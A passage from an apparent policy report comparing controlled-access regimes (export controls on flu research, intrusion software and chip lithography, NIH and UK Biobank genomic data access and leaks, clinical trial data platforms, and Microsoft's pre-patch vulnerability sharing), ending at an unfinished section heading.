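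In June 2015 an appeals court threw out that decision without settling the question. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence and so had suffered no harm. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, complained of a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing publications. He told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed they still had to apply. A scientist who disagreed would have to refuse to apply, or be turned down, and then go to court before publishing, which is a lot to ask of someone whose career depends on publishing the paper.

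An American in Fouchier's position would probably not have needed a licence. The US definition of fundamental research includes applied work and depends on whether scientists are free to publish the results, whereas the European exemption depends on the purpose of the research. The American approach is easier for a scientist to follow, but it is awkward when a team withholds part of its work. If the US board had persuaded an American team to withhold its methods, those methods would no longer have counted as research for publication and could have come under export control.

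The Dutch rule also depended on a list. Fouchier told CIDRAP (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013) that the rule would not affect his planned work on H7N9 because that virus was not on the list. H7N9, a different bird flu virus, had killed 43 people in China that year. He estimated that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need licences if other EU countries followed the Dutch example.

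As a compromise, Enemark proposes that the government license a paper for named recipients only. This would have suited scientists who needed the details to watch for dangerous mutations. But he also wants the government to send the findings to diplomats from every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody suspects a secret weapons programme. It would be hard to stop the details from spreading once that many governments had a copy.

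### The intrusion software rule

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries agree to control exports of the same weapons and dual-use goods, though each decides which exports to license. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine runs. They were worried about companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

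The new rule covered products for making, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that they used much of the same technology for defence. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to write code that exploits it, and then explain that code to a software company whose engineers may be in several countries.

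BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Under the rules on deemed exports, an American company could even have needed a licence before two of its own employees discussed a flaw in the same office. BIS withdrew the proposal and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate.

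Wassenaar members agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology that people exchange when they report flaws or respond to attacks. BIS published a new American rule in October 2021, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work and tighter conditions for some foreign governments. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Security researchers' complaints led to these changes. Unlike Schedule I researchers, they had the advantage that the world's largest technology companies shared their complaints.

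The rule has been less effective against spyware. The EU adopted the original version at the end of 2014. Italy still gave Hacking Team, a Milan company with a record of selling to repressive governments, a licence to export to many countries. It withdrew the licence only in 2016, after the company's files had leaked. Officials use a control list to decide which sales to examine, but they can still approve sales by a company from their own country.

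### Why some controls last longer

Encryption was poorly suited to export control. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies that made or sold it, and textbooks described the methods. All the major producing countries had some controls, but they did not agree on how strict to be. A German bank that could not buy a strong encryption product from a California company could buy one in Germany.

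The machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips are a much better candidate for export controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML and Nikon, a Japanese company, make the best machines of the previous generation. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments can therefore restrict the supply together. Japan added the older type to its export list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, according to BIS. US rules can cover some of these foreign machines even if they contain only a tiny share of controlled American parts, but not if the exporting country controls the machines itself. This gives other countries a reason to cooperate.

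It also helps if written instructions are not enough. People who build such machines rely on tacit know-how, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. Tacit know-how matters in biology too. Enemark cites research on weapons programmes by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the use of acquired knowledge depends heavily on how an organization is run, which does not transfer easily. A terrorist with Fouchier's paper would still have needed a capable laboratory and people who could make the experiments work. This makes the paper less dangerous, but it also means that the licence added less protection than its supporters might suppose. Enemark fairly replies that a good paper saves a would-be attacker time by gathering scattered information and explaining it clearly.

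Allied agreement is of little use without the other two conditions. The Wassenaar members agreed to control intrusion software, but many small companies could write it and some governments wanted to buy it. Even when all three conditions are met, a control may only delay the spread of a technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Export controls had kept ASML from selling the machines to China, but some of the people who knew how to build them had gone to work in China.

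## Controlled-access genomic databases and their data access committees

The committees that control access to human genetic data ask what the recipient plans to do with it, whereas export officials mostly ask where technical data is going. NIH maintains or supports 28 repositories of individual people's genetic records, and researchers have to apply to use 21 of them, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025). The best known is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links genetic data to information about health and other traits.

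Scientists remove names, birth dates and similar details from the records before depositing them, and give each person a random code. This de-identification lowers the risk of exposure but can't eliminate it, because almost everyone's genome is unique. A person who already has someone's genetic profile could look for a match in the records.

### Why NIH restricted pooled data

NIH always required permission to see individual records in dbGaP, but at first anyone could download a study's pooled results, such as the share of patients who carried a particular genetic variant. Scientists assumed that nobody could pick out one person from an average over a thousand people.

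In August 2008 Nils Homer, David Craig and colleagues showed in *PLoS Genetics* that this assumption was wrong. Their test compares a person's genetic profile with the pool and with a reference population of similar ancestry. At each marker *j*, a place in the genome where people often differ, it calculates:

*D*<sub>*j*</sub> = |*Y*<sub>*j*</sub> − *P*<sub>*j*</sub>| − |*Y*<sub>*j*</sub> − *M*<sub>*j*</sub>|

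Here *Y* is the share of the person's two gene copies that carry the variant (0, ½ or 1), *P* is the variant's frequency in the reference population, and *M* is its frequency in the pool. *D* is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population.

Suppose 30% of gene copies in the reference population carry a variant, and a woman with two copies of it joins a study of 1,000 people. Her presence raises the expected frequency in the pool from 30% to 30.07%. Chance alone typically moves it about one percentage point, so one marker cannot show whether she took part. But over hundreds of thousands of markers, the chance differences largely cancel out, while the tiny shifts she causes add up. The test divides the average *D* by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of markers grows. Homer's team could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the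 DNA in a mixture.

If everyone in the pool has schizophrenia, matching someone's DNA to it reveals their diagnosis. However, whoever runs the test must already have that person's genetic profile. Rosemary Braun and colleagues found in 2009 that the test can also give many false positives when the reference population doesn't closely resemble the pool.

NIH took the pooled results off its public site in August 2008 and required scientists to apply for access. Ten years later it made most of them public again but kept the restriction for studies it considered sensitive. In a proposed policy, NIH (2025) gave pooled results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls.

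The case for restricting individual records is stronger. GAO lists three reasons NIH may restrict them: participants agreed only to certain uses, the data could reveal something stigmatizing or illegal, or someone might be able to re-identify the participants.

### From application to annual report

Suppose an epidemiologist at a state university wants to study the genetics of asthma with data from dbGaP. In her request, she describes her project, names the datasets she wants and lists the colleagues who will work with them. A university official must also sign the request, which makes the university responsible for how she uses the data. NC State University's *NIH Controlled Access Data, Institutional Certificates, and the IRB* (2026) divides these duties among the researcher, the ethics board and an institutional official.

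The records a researcher can use depend on what the participants agreed to. People in the same study may have signed different consent forms, so NIH groups their records by consent. One group may allow any health research, another only research on diabetes, and a third may exclude companies. An epidemiologist studying asthma can use the first group but not the second.

The researcher's request then goes to a data access committee of NIH staff, which checks that the project fits the consent terms and considers whether it could harm a group of people through discrimination. The committee does not judge whether the project is good science.

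If the committee approves, a data use agreement binds her and the university. She may use the data only for the project she described, may not try to identify anyone, and must report a security breach within 24 hours of discovering it. She can then download the files to the university's computers. Each year she reports on her work and applies to renew her access, or closes the project and destroys the data.

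The committees received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78%, according to GAO. They reject a much larger share than the FBI does when it checks people who work with pathogens. Some refusals may simply mean that the project did not fit the consent terms. The approval rate also does not show how long applicants waited.

*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, cites NIH's total of more than 92,000 approvals since 2007. GAO's figures imply about 37,000 in 2023 alone. The two totals probably count different things, perhaps because only one includes annual renewals.

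### Bryan Pesta and the ABCD Study

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since they were nine or ten, collecting brain scans, test results and DNA. NIH controls access to the data. Around 2020, it gave access to Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, although it was already investigating him for misusing data from another study of children.

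In April 2018, Pesta had applied for that earlier data, which came from the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort. He told NIH he was studying sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. McIntire reports, based on emails from a later lawsuit, that Pesta was working with a group that wanted to study race and intelligence and believed NIH would not approve the topic.

NIH approved the request. Pesta and John Fuerst, a graduate student in the group, analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Pesta also uploaded genetic data to a foreign DNA laboratory without NIH's permission. In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper arguing that genes probably explained why people with more European ancestry scored higher on intelligence tests. Geneticists criticized the paper for neglecting other explanations. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says his research was sound.

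The paper was unrelated to the project NIH had approved. In September 2019 NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data and opened an investigation. About a year later, before finishing that investigation, it approved his ABCD request. McIntire asked why, and NIH did not answer the question.

ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* states that Pesta gave NIH misleading information, used ABCD data for purposes outside his approved application and shared it with an unauthorized person. The study's leaders learned of the problem when another researcher told them about social media posts, according to ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*. Neither McIntire nor the study's leaders say what project Pesta described in his application.

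In 2021 NIH found that Pesta had committed misconduct with the Philadelphia data and suspended him from its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. It also told him to delete the data. He told university investigators that he had, but he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy. Cleveland State fired him in 2022. He sued, but the courts ruled that the university had fired him for misusing the data, not for his conclusions.

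Suspending Pesta's access did little to stop his associates, who had no access of their own to suspend. Fuerst and others continued to cite ABCD data, including in a 2024 book that mentions the study about 200 times.

The study's leaders dispute part of McIntire's account, saying that the *Times* credited Pesta with 16 articles based on ABCD data when he had published none. But McIntire attributes "at least 16 papers" to the whole group. The study's leaders also confirm that the person who received the data from Pesta went on to post material on preprint sites and in obscure outlets, so the data leaked even if their correction is right.

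They also say that this was not a breach of confidentiality, because nobody learned the children's names. That distinction matters, but several families told McIntire they would never have taken part if they had known that people could use the data to promote racial division. The study's leaders had decided not to tell the families about the misuse, fearing that the news would distress them and bring the claims more attention.

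### What happens after a download

NIH officials told GAO that they do not routinely check whether researchers encrypt downloaded data or restrict access to the servers that hold it. They investigate when they have reason to suspect a problem. Once researchers have a copy, NIH therefore relies largely on their promise to follow the rules.

GAO warned in April 2025 that NIH "may be missing violations." NIH officials said that the volume of research would make comprehensive reviews difficult, but GAO replied that they were not making full use of the progress reports they already collected. It recommended regular monitoring that took account of NIH's limited resources, and NIH agreed. McIntire describes the criticism somewhat differently, writing that GAO found NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads.

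NIH gave GAO details of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite an NIH database in a paper, which GAO did not consider security violations. Seven involved research outside the approved project, and another seven were security breaches such as compromised servers. Three involved prohibited secondary research, three involved access by unapproved people, and three involved data that still contained identifying details. The other seven were of various kinds and included at least one case where NIH's own systems let unapproved users in.

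McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007, using government records. That would be about one for every 1,500 approvals in NIH's total. The rate is low, but it includes only detected violations.

The 40 violations came to light through the committees' reviews of annual and final reports, researchers' own admissions, or whistleblowers. GAO does not say how many came from each. NIH often did not punish people who reported a mistake and quickly corrected it. This leniency gives honest researchers a reason to come forward, but it does not help with someone who means to deceive. Pesta submitted updates on his work, but McIntire found that none plainly described what the group intended to do.

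McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained ABCD data by falsely claiming an affiliation with an American university. His sources are a former NIH official and Terry Jernigan, one of the study's directors. NIH says it has made changes to prevent this from happening again.

### New standards and banned countries

Since January 2025, NIH has required institutions that use its restricted genomic data to attest that their computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, or an equivalent. This should reduce thefts from badly protected servers. But an attestation is another promise, and GAO kept its recommendation on monitoring after learning of the new requirement.

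The ABCD data has also moved to a new NIH platform with stricter rules. Users must complete training and pass a test. Anyone with a record of data misuse or scientific misconduct is ineligible, but this rule might not have stopped Pesta in 2020, since NIH had not yet reached a finding against him. To block a similar request, NIH would also need to withhold new data from people under investigation, at least when the suspected misuse is serious.

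NIH took a much blunter approach to six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. In April 2024 it told its committees to reject new requests from researchers there, but it still considered renewals. A year later it barred institutions in those countries from its controlled-access repositories altogether. US intelligence officials fear that foreign governments could use Americans' genetic data for surveillance or coercion, or to gain an advantage in medicine.

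About 7% of requests in fiscal year 2023, roughly 3,300, came from countries of concern, almost all from China. The committees had approved them at about the same rate as other requests. NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved these countries. They wanted the ban partly because a few requests had looked suspicious and partly because reviewing so many took too much work.

The clean record is weak evidence that the risk was low, because a government that secretly copied data from a university would not report itself. But the ban probably excludes many honest scientists, and it works only if NIH knows where applicants are. The researcher with the false affiliation got past an earlier restriction of this kind. Unlike the deemed export rule, the ban depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese scientist at an American university can still apply.

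### UK Biobank records for sale

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. Starting in 2012, it let approved researchers download records, and tens of thousands did so over the next 12 years.

Some of those records later appeared on public websites because UK Biobank users accidentally posted them with their computer code, which journals often require scientists to publish. The charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote to participants in March 2026 after *The Guardian* reported on the problem. A reporter had found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the data using personal details that the volunteer supplied, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help.

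A more serious case followed in April. An anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) reports that its staff went through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or already-public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 people.

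UK Biobank traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead scientist said that someone not registered on the project had used an approved colleague's account to export data. Nobody has fully explained the third. UK Biobank could not independently verify the hospitals' explanations. It banned the institutions, and Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that no data was sold. In the two explained cases, the data leaked after UK Biobank had approved access, so stricter vetting of the registered researchers would probably not have stopped the leaks.

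UK Biobank already paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but neither that company nor UK Biobank's other checks found the listings. An independent expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip. Missing the listings also weakens one of UK Biobank's answers to an earlier allegation. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a group of race researchers claimed to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* replied that none of the people named had ever been approved, and that a specialist search had found nothing of concern. But people can get leaked data without approval, and a search can miss it. UK Biobank also had stronger reasons to doubt the claim, including the group's reference to a type of file that UK Biobank does not use.

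Many downloaded copies are still outside UK Biobank's control. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their data after their contracts ended. About 1,200 projects were still entitled to keep their copies in April 2026. UK Biobank can demand confirmation and carry out audits, but an audit cannot prove that nobody kept a copy on another disk.

By 22 May 2026, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Many more were angry that they had learned of the listings from the news.

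### Trusted research environments

Since 2024 UK Biobank has required most researchers to analyse its data on an online platform instead of downloading it. The platform was intended to be a trusted research environment. Organizations that run such environments often use a framework called the Five Safes, which grew out of work at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. UK Biobank had adopted the framework well before the listings appeared.

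| Element | What the organization asks | UK Biobank's approach before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Could the records identify someone? | Removed names, addresses and other identifiers |
| Safe projects | Is this an acceptable use? | Approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Can we trust these users? | Checked researchers' backgrounds and institutions |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace protect the data? | Relied on contracts, then moved most work to its platform |
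| Safe outputs | Could the results expose someone? | Reviewed publications |

The last row was the weak point. The platform stopped people from downloading the original files but let them export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained participants' records. UK Biobank reviewed the papers scientists published, but that review did not cover files they never intended to publish. An organization can therefore have an answer for each of the Five Safes and still leave a large gap.

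A data use agreement forbids a scientist from giving a colleague the data, but a complete environment can stop her from taking it out at all. If she has no copy of the records, she can't accidentally post them with her code. The owner can also see what she does and end her access without trusting her to delete anything. Anyone who designs tiers of access for pathogen data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, will face the same choice between relying on a contract and keeping the files in one place.

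But these benefits depend on how well the environment works. NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health data from a million Americans, requires researchers to use a cloud platform. It carries out random audits and is alerted automatically when someone moves a large amount of data. But a government audit found that NIH had not ensured that the platform's operator properly limited access, FedScoop reported. The auditors recommended a control to prevent downloads of restricted data, and NIH agreed, according to Digital Health Insights.

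Deciding what researchers may take out of a controlled-access database is also hard. A table of averages is usually safe, but UK Biobank's oversight committee warns that an AI model trained on participants' records might later reproduce some of them. Reviewers therefore have to check trained models as well as spreadsheets.

A secure environment could have kept the children's records away from Pesta's associates, but output checks would not have solved the whole ABCD problem. An approved scientist can still run a misleading analysis inside the environment and leave with a chart that identifies nobody. The ABCD Study's leaders acknowledge that technical safeguards cannot prevent people from misinterpreting data. Reviewers could refuse to release misleading charts, but they would then be judging scientific conclusions, which is much more intrusive than checking for personal records.

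UK Biobank estimated that doing the checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It plans to automate most of the work with a system it expects to complete in the first half of 2027. Some researchers also need software that the platform does not have. Scientists who analyse medical images objected to the move for this reason, and UK Biobank granted exemptions that let about 200 institutions continue to download data.

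An environment can also fail for everyone at once. UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April 2026, which stopped running analyses. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* says that the closure shut out more than 20,000 researchers. Researchers complained that they might miss thesis deadlines and funders' targets. UK Biobank at first expected to reopen in early May. In mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with closer checks on researchers and their institutions. Scientists with legitimate downloads could presumably keep working during the closure.

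The strictest environments may attract very few users. The CDC lets researchers analyse restricted genetic data from its national health survey only through a secure data centre, whose staff check the results before releasing them. It has approved 12 requests since the 2018 fiscal year. Few researchers use the platforms that drug companies set up to share clinical trial records, either. The reason is unclear in both cases, as it usually is when a resource goes unused.

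## Clinical trial data platforms that few researchers use

Drug companies that share patient records from their clinical trials report hardly any misuse but have struggled to attract users, which is the opposite of UK Biobank's problem.

The records let outsiders check a company's conclusions and study questions the company never asked, such as whether a drug works less well in older people. In *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (2024), Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, argues for sharing the records. About half of clinical trials never appear in a journal, and published reports often give incomplete safety data, so doctors and patients make decisions on partial evidence.

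### From proposal to analysis

Ross co-founded the YODA Project, which decides who may use trial records that come mostly from Johnson & Johnson. The company pays for the project, but Yale decides on each proposal. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) began in 2013 as a GlaxoSmithKline initiative and grew into a consortium of drug companies and research funders. The non-profit Vivli opened its platform in 2018 and listed 8,711 studies from 59 contributors in October 2026.

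Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* sets out what researchers must do to use data from the trials YODA holds. A psychiatrist who wants to reanalyse several schizophrenia trials, for example, needs an employer that can oversee research and sign a contract on her behalf. Her team must take courses on privacy and research ethics and declare any conflicts of interest. She must then submit a proposal that names the trials she needs and explains her statistical methods.

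YODA checks that a researcher's proposal has scientific merit and that the data could answer her question. Johnson & Johnson checks whether anyone is already doing similar work, though an overlap does not disqualify her. YODA aims to decide within 30 days, and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving a signed data use agreement. She normally analyses the records on a secure platform that does not let her copy or download them. Her access lasts a year, and she can apply to extend it.

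At both CSDR and Vivli, the companies first check that the data is available, and an independent panel then reviews the proposal. Unlike NIH's genomic data committees, these panels judge the quality of the science. Some Vivli contributors let approved users download data, according to Vivli's *Data Request Overview*.

Some companies had feared that rivals would exploit the data or that critics would use it to disprove their results. Kochhar, Knoppers and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical trial data sharing*, reported that nothing of the kind had happened at CSDR. Ross says that YODA has had no privacy breaches and no false safety scares. These reassuring accounts come from people who help run the platforms, and neither explains how anyone looked for misuse.

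### The 2016 count

A team at Duke University reviewed the proposals submitted to YODA, CSDR and SOAR from each platform's launch, in 2013 at the earliest, to the end of 2015 (Navar, Pencina and colleagues, *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data*, 2016). Duke itself runs SOAR, which handles requests for Bristol-Myers Squibb's trials. The team also classified the approved projects by aim and looked for publications.

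Researchers had requested 505 of the 3,255 trials the platforms offered, or about one in six, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Of 234 proposals, 177 had passed the initial checks, and the review panels rejected 12 of those, or 6.8%. Pink Sheet, a drug industry publication, reported that the panels had approved 154 proposals but only 113 had data sharing agreements. Some of the other 41 may have been waiting for a signature when the count ended.

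The one-in-six figure somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because many of the trials were small, early ones that might interest few outsiders. Researchers had requested about a quarter of the Phase III trials, the large trials companies use to seek drug approval, and about 8% of the rest.

Only five of the 113 projects set out to check the companies' work by testing a trial's main result. One of the five had produced a publication, which contradicted the original result. Ann Marie Navar, who led the study, said in *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (Proffitt, 2016) that her team had expected more such work. But the team was impressed by the range of other projects, which included four studies of how patients respond to placebos.

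### Growth since 2016

Low early totals did not prove that the platforms had failed, because nobody can say how many requests a new service should receive. Johnson & Johnson had received only 25 requests through YODA by November 2015, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2015). Ross and colleagues told the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, that YODA's early experience had shown demand. If they were right, requests should have grown as more researchers heard of the platforms.

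The table shows each platform's approximate yearly average for two periods. The earlier YODA total comes from the National Academies' *Data-Sharing Platforms* (2020), the later CSDR total from ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's *Metrics*, and the earlier Vivli total from Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022).

| Platform | Earlier period | Requests a year | Later period | Requests a year |
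|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| YODA | Late 2014 to November 2019 | 27 | November 2019 to April 2024 | 56 |
| CSDR | 2014 to 2018 | 88 | February 2019 to March 2024 | 55 |
| Vivli | July 2018 to November 2022 | 143 | November 2022 to October 2026 | 416 |

Demand doubled at YODA, as Ross's view would predict, and nearly tripled at Vivli, which opened after the 2016 count. Demand fell at CSDR, partly because companies left. Roche was a member in 2019, but its data statement in *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors* now directs researchers to Vivli. Such moves explain only a little of Vivli's growth, because Vivli gained far more requests than CSDR lost.

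Vivli still receives few requests for such a large collection, about five a year for every 100 studies it lists. NIH's genomic committees, by comparison, have received tens of thousands of requests in a single year.

By April 2024 researchers had requested 89.5% of YODA's 459 trials at least once. Kochhar and colleagues found that researchers had requested 1,457 of the more than 4,000 studies CSDR had ever listed, and most of those 1,457 only once or twice. Vivli reports 5,566 studies "accessed" but does not say whether it counts a study again each time someone uses it.

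YODA's record shows that researchers will put up with proposals, contracts and a secure platform if they want the data enough. It doesn't show that YODA has better procedures than CSDR, because Johnson & Johnson's trials may be more useful to outsiders.

### Where applicants drop out

CSDR publishes what happened to proposals at each stage, so readers can compare refusals with withdrawals. These are its totals up to April 2024.

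| Stage | Proposals entering | Applicant withdrew, stopped replying or declined the terms | Platform turned it down | Still in process | Moved on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial checks | 757 | 134 | 26 | 4 | 593 |
| Panel review | 593 | 17 | 91 | 1 | 484 |
| Contract | 484 | 64 | 0 | 36 | 384 |
| Data preparation | 384 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 374 |

Applicants abandoned 222 proposals, almost twice as many as the platform turned down. The panel's 91 negative decisions include proposals that it told applicants to revise and resubmit, so the number of outright refusals is lower. By early 2019 the panel had rejected 55 proposals, and applicants had revised and resubmitted 34 of them.

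YODA rejected only two of its first 385 requests. Vivli refuses more often. By October 2026 it had approved 1,054 requests and denied 281, or about 21% of those decided, up from 15% in November 2022. Clinical Research News reported that some of the earlier refusals were for requests that fell outside the contributor's sharing policy or sought data the trial had never collected. But researchers had withdrawn 865 requests, about three times as many as Vivli had denied.

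A withdrawal doesn't always mean that the process discouraged someone. YODA closes some requests because it does not hold the data or because nobody can adequately de-identify it. A team may also withdraw because it loses a member or finds a better source.

Kochhar and colleagues found that 54 of the 222 teams with access to CSDR data, about a quarter, had never logged in, even though they had written a proposal, won the panel's approval and persuaded their institution to sign a contract.

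### Why researchers give up or stay away

The application form is probably a minor obstacle. A team that obtained two datasets through CSDR reported in *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* that submitting a request took 30 to 60 minutes.

The wait afterwards is much longer. Kochhar and colleagues reported a median of 190 days from submission to access at CSDR. Roche says that approval through Vivli usually takes two to five months. In 2019 YODA reviewed proposals in about two weeks, but negotiating the contract often added three months or more.

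At a 2019 workshop that the National Academies summarized, CSDR's chair, Scott Shaunessy, called the contract "the single biggest obstacle" to faster access. CSDR's member companies had already agreed on a standard version that he considered favourable to researchers' institutions, but the institutions still wanted to negotiate, which caused much of the delay.

Researchers also have to apply before they can see much of what they are asking for. *Discoverability of information on clinical trial data-sharing platforms* (Wilson and Huser, 2021) examined ten datasets on each of seven platforms in early 2019. Only CSDR and Vivli did not let visitors open any data dictionaries, which explain what each variable means. A researcher could wait months for access and then learn that the trial had not measured what she needed. Platforms could easily make the dictionaries public, since they contain no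 patient records.

Secure workspaces make leaks less likely, but they also make the data less useful, particularly for meta-analysis, which combines data from many trials. Colin Baigent of Oxford told the 2019 workshop that the platforms do not readily allow the more sophisticated methods, so he tries to get copies of the data directly from whoever ran the trial. If the trials are on different platforms, a team often has to make separate requests and run parallel analyses. Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney also concluded in *Sharing individual participant data* (2022) that some platforms do not give researchers the full benefit of patient-level records.

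Money is another obstacle. The data is free, but analyzing it requires skilled statisticians, and 68% of the 113 projects in the 2016 count had no direct funding. The platforms are also expensive for the companies to maintain, and Kochhar and colleagues doubted that this arrangement was sustainable with so few users.

The career rewards of reusing shared trial data are modest. *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use* compared papers based on such data with other articles in the same journals and found no systematic advantage in citations or media attention, although a small one remains possible. In Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), Ross recalled that many early users treated the data as an "extra" project and often failed to finish. YODA now checks each year whether anyone is still working on each project.

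Some researchers may never have heard of the platforms. Eric Peterson, who directed Duke's clinical research institute, blamed the low numbers in 2016 on "a failure to get the word out", and Ross still listed awareness as a challenge in 2024. But visitors to Vivli have run 386,066 searches and submitted 2,233 requests, or about one request for every 170 searches. One person may search dozens of times, so we can't calculate from this what share of visitors apply, but it suggests that many people search Vivli without requesting data.

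The evidence is strongest for delays and contracts, because CSDR's records show applicants leaving while they wait. The other causes mostly affect people before they apply, so the platforms' records contain little evidence of them. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of eligible researchers why they stayed away.

### Approval rates and use

An approval rate is the share of decided applications that a panel accepts. Suppose 1,000 scientists could make good use of a restricted dataset, 100 apply and 95 are approved. The approval rate is 95%, but only 9.5% of the scientists who could use the data have access. If a quarter of the approved scientists never log in, as happened at CSDR, about 7% use the data.

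A harder application can raise the approval rate, because people with less time or weaker support give up before a panel sees their proposals. An AI company that vets biologists could truthfully say that it approves almost all applicants, even if most of the biologists it hopes to serve never apply.

The people who run an access regime can look for this problem by publishing a few more figures:

- how many people start an application, and how many leave at each stage and why
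- the time from first submission to first use, including for the slowest tenth of applicants
- how many approved users log in, and how many finish their work
- what share of the available material anyone has ever requested
- which countries and kinds of institution the applicants come from.

The last of these matters because an overall total can hide the absence of whole groups of users. CSDR received proposals from more than 30 countries, but very few came from poorer countries. Kochhar and colleagues suspected that the panel's demand for statistical expertise favoured well-funded institutions.

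None of these figures would count scientists who never visited the site. To find them, a platform would have to start from an outside list, such as researchers who recently published on a disease, and ask whether they had needed the data and what they had done instead. CSDR planned a simpler survey of the teams that never logged in, whose names it already had.

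## Sharing software flaws with vetted companies before a patch

A company that discovers a flaw in its software usually keeps the flaw secret until it has written a patch, an update that removes it. During this period, called an embargo, the company may tell selected outsiders so that they can prepare. This early warning is valuable only until the patch comes out, unlike clinical trial records, which stay useful while a researcher waits for access.

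Since 2008, Microsoft has shared software flaws with vetted companies before releasing a patch, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which had 81 members in 2021, according to the news site TechCentral. The members are mostly companies that sell antivirus software and other security products. They use the information to protect Microsoft's customers, but it could also help someone attack those customers.

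### What early notice gains

A patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the new version of the software with the old one, then attack customers who have not yet installed the patch. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed MAPP at the time, explained that security companies used to race attackers to do the same analysis so that their products could recognize and block attacks. Before MAPP, customers got this protection hours or days after the patch, but with early notice it was usually ready when the patch came out.

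Customers need the protection because many install patches late. A hospital, for example, may first check that an update will not break its booking system. In March 2021 Microsoft released an emergency patch for Exchange, its email server software, during a wave of attacks that made the news within days. A week later, 100,000 of the world's 400,000 Exchange servers still lacked the patch, according to a timeline by KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a journalist's website.

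Outsiders cannot easily tell how many attacks the early notices have stopped. Members report to Microsoft which flaws they built protections for and what those protections detected, but Microsoft does not seem to publish the totals. Van Horenbeeck thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, though he was judging his own programme. He also acknowledged that MAPP cannot help with a flaw that attackers find before Microsoft does.

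### Who qualifies and what they receive

Microsoft requires members to sell security products that actively protect its customers, and to build those protections themselves. Members may not sell tools for attacking networks, even tools that customers use to test their own defences. They must also show that they can keep Microsoft's information safe, disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties, and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

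Members receive a technical description of each flaw and advice on detecting attacks. Some also get demonstration code that triggers the flaw, so they can test their products. How much notice members get depends on their tier.

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | New members, and those whose governments require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Members with no such duty |
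| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share data about attacks |
| Validate | Not published | Companies that Microsoft invites to test its advice |

TechCentral reported in 2021 that the invited companies sometimes heard about flaws weeks before the patch. Ten days after each monthly release, every member must send Microsoft feedback on the information it received. A second report, on the protections it built, is due after 30 days. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet these requirements, so a company can't join just to collect secrets. But a company could build good protections and still misuse the information.

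### The 2012 leak

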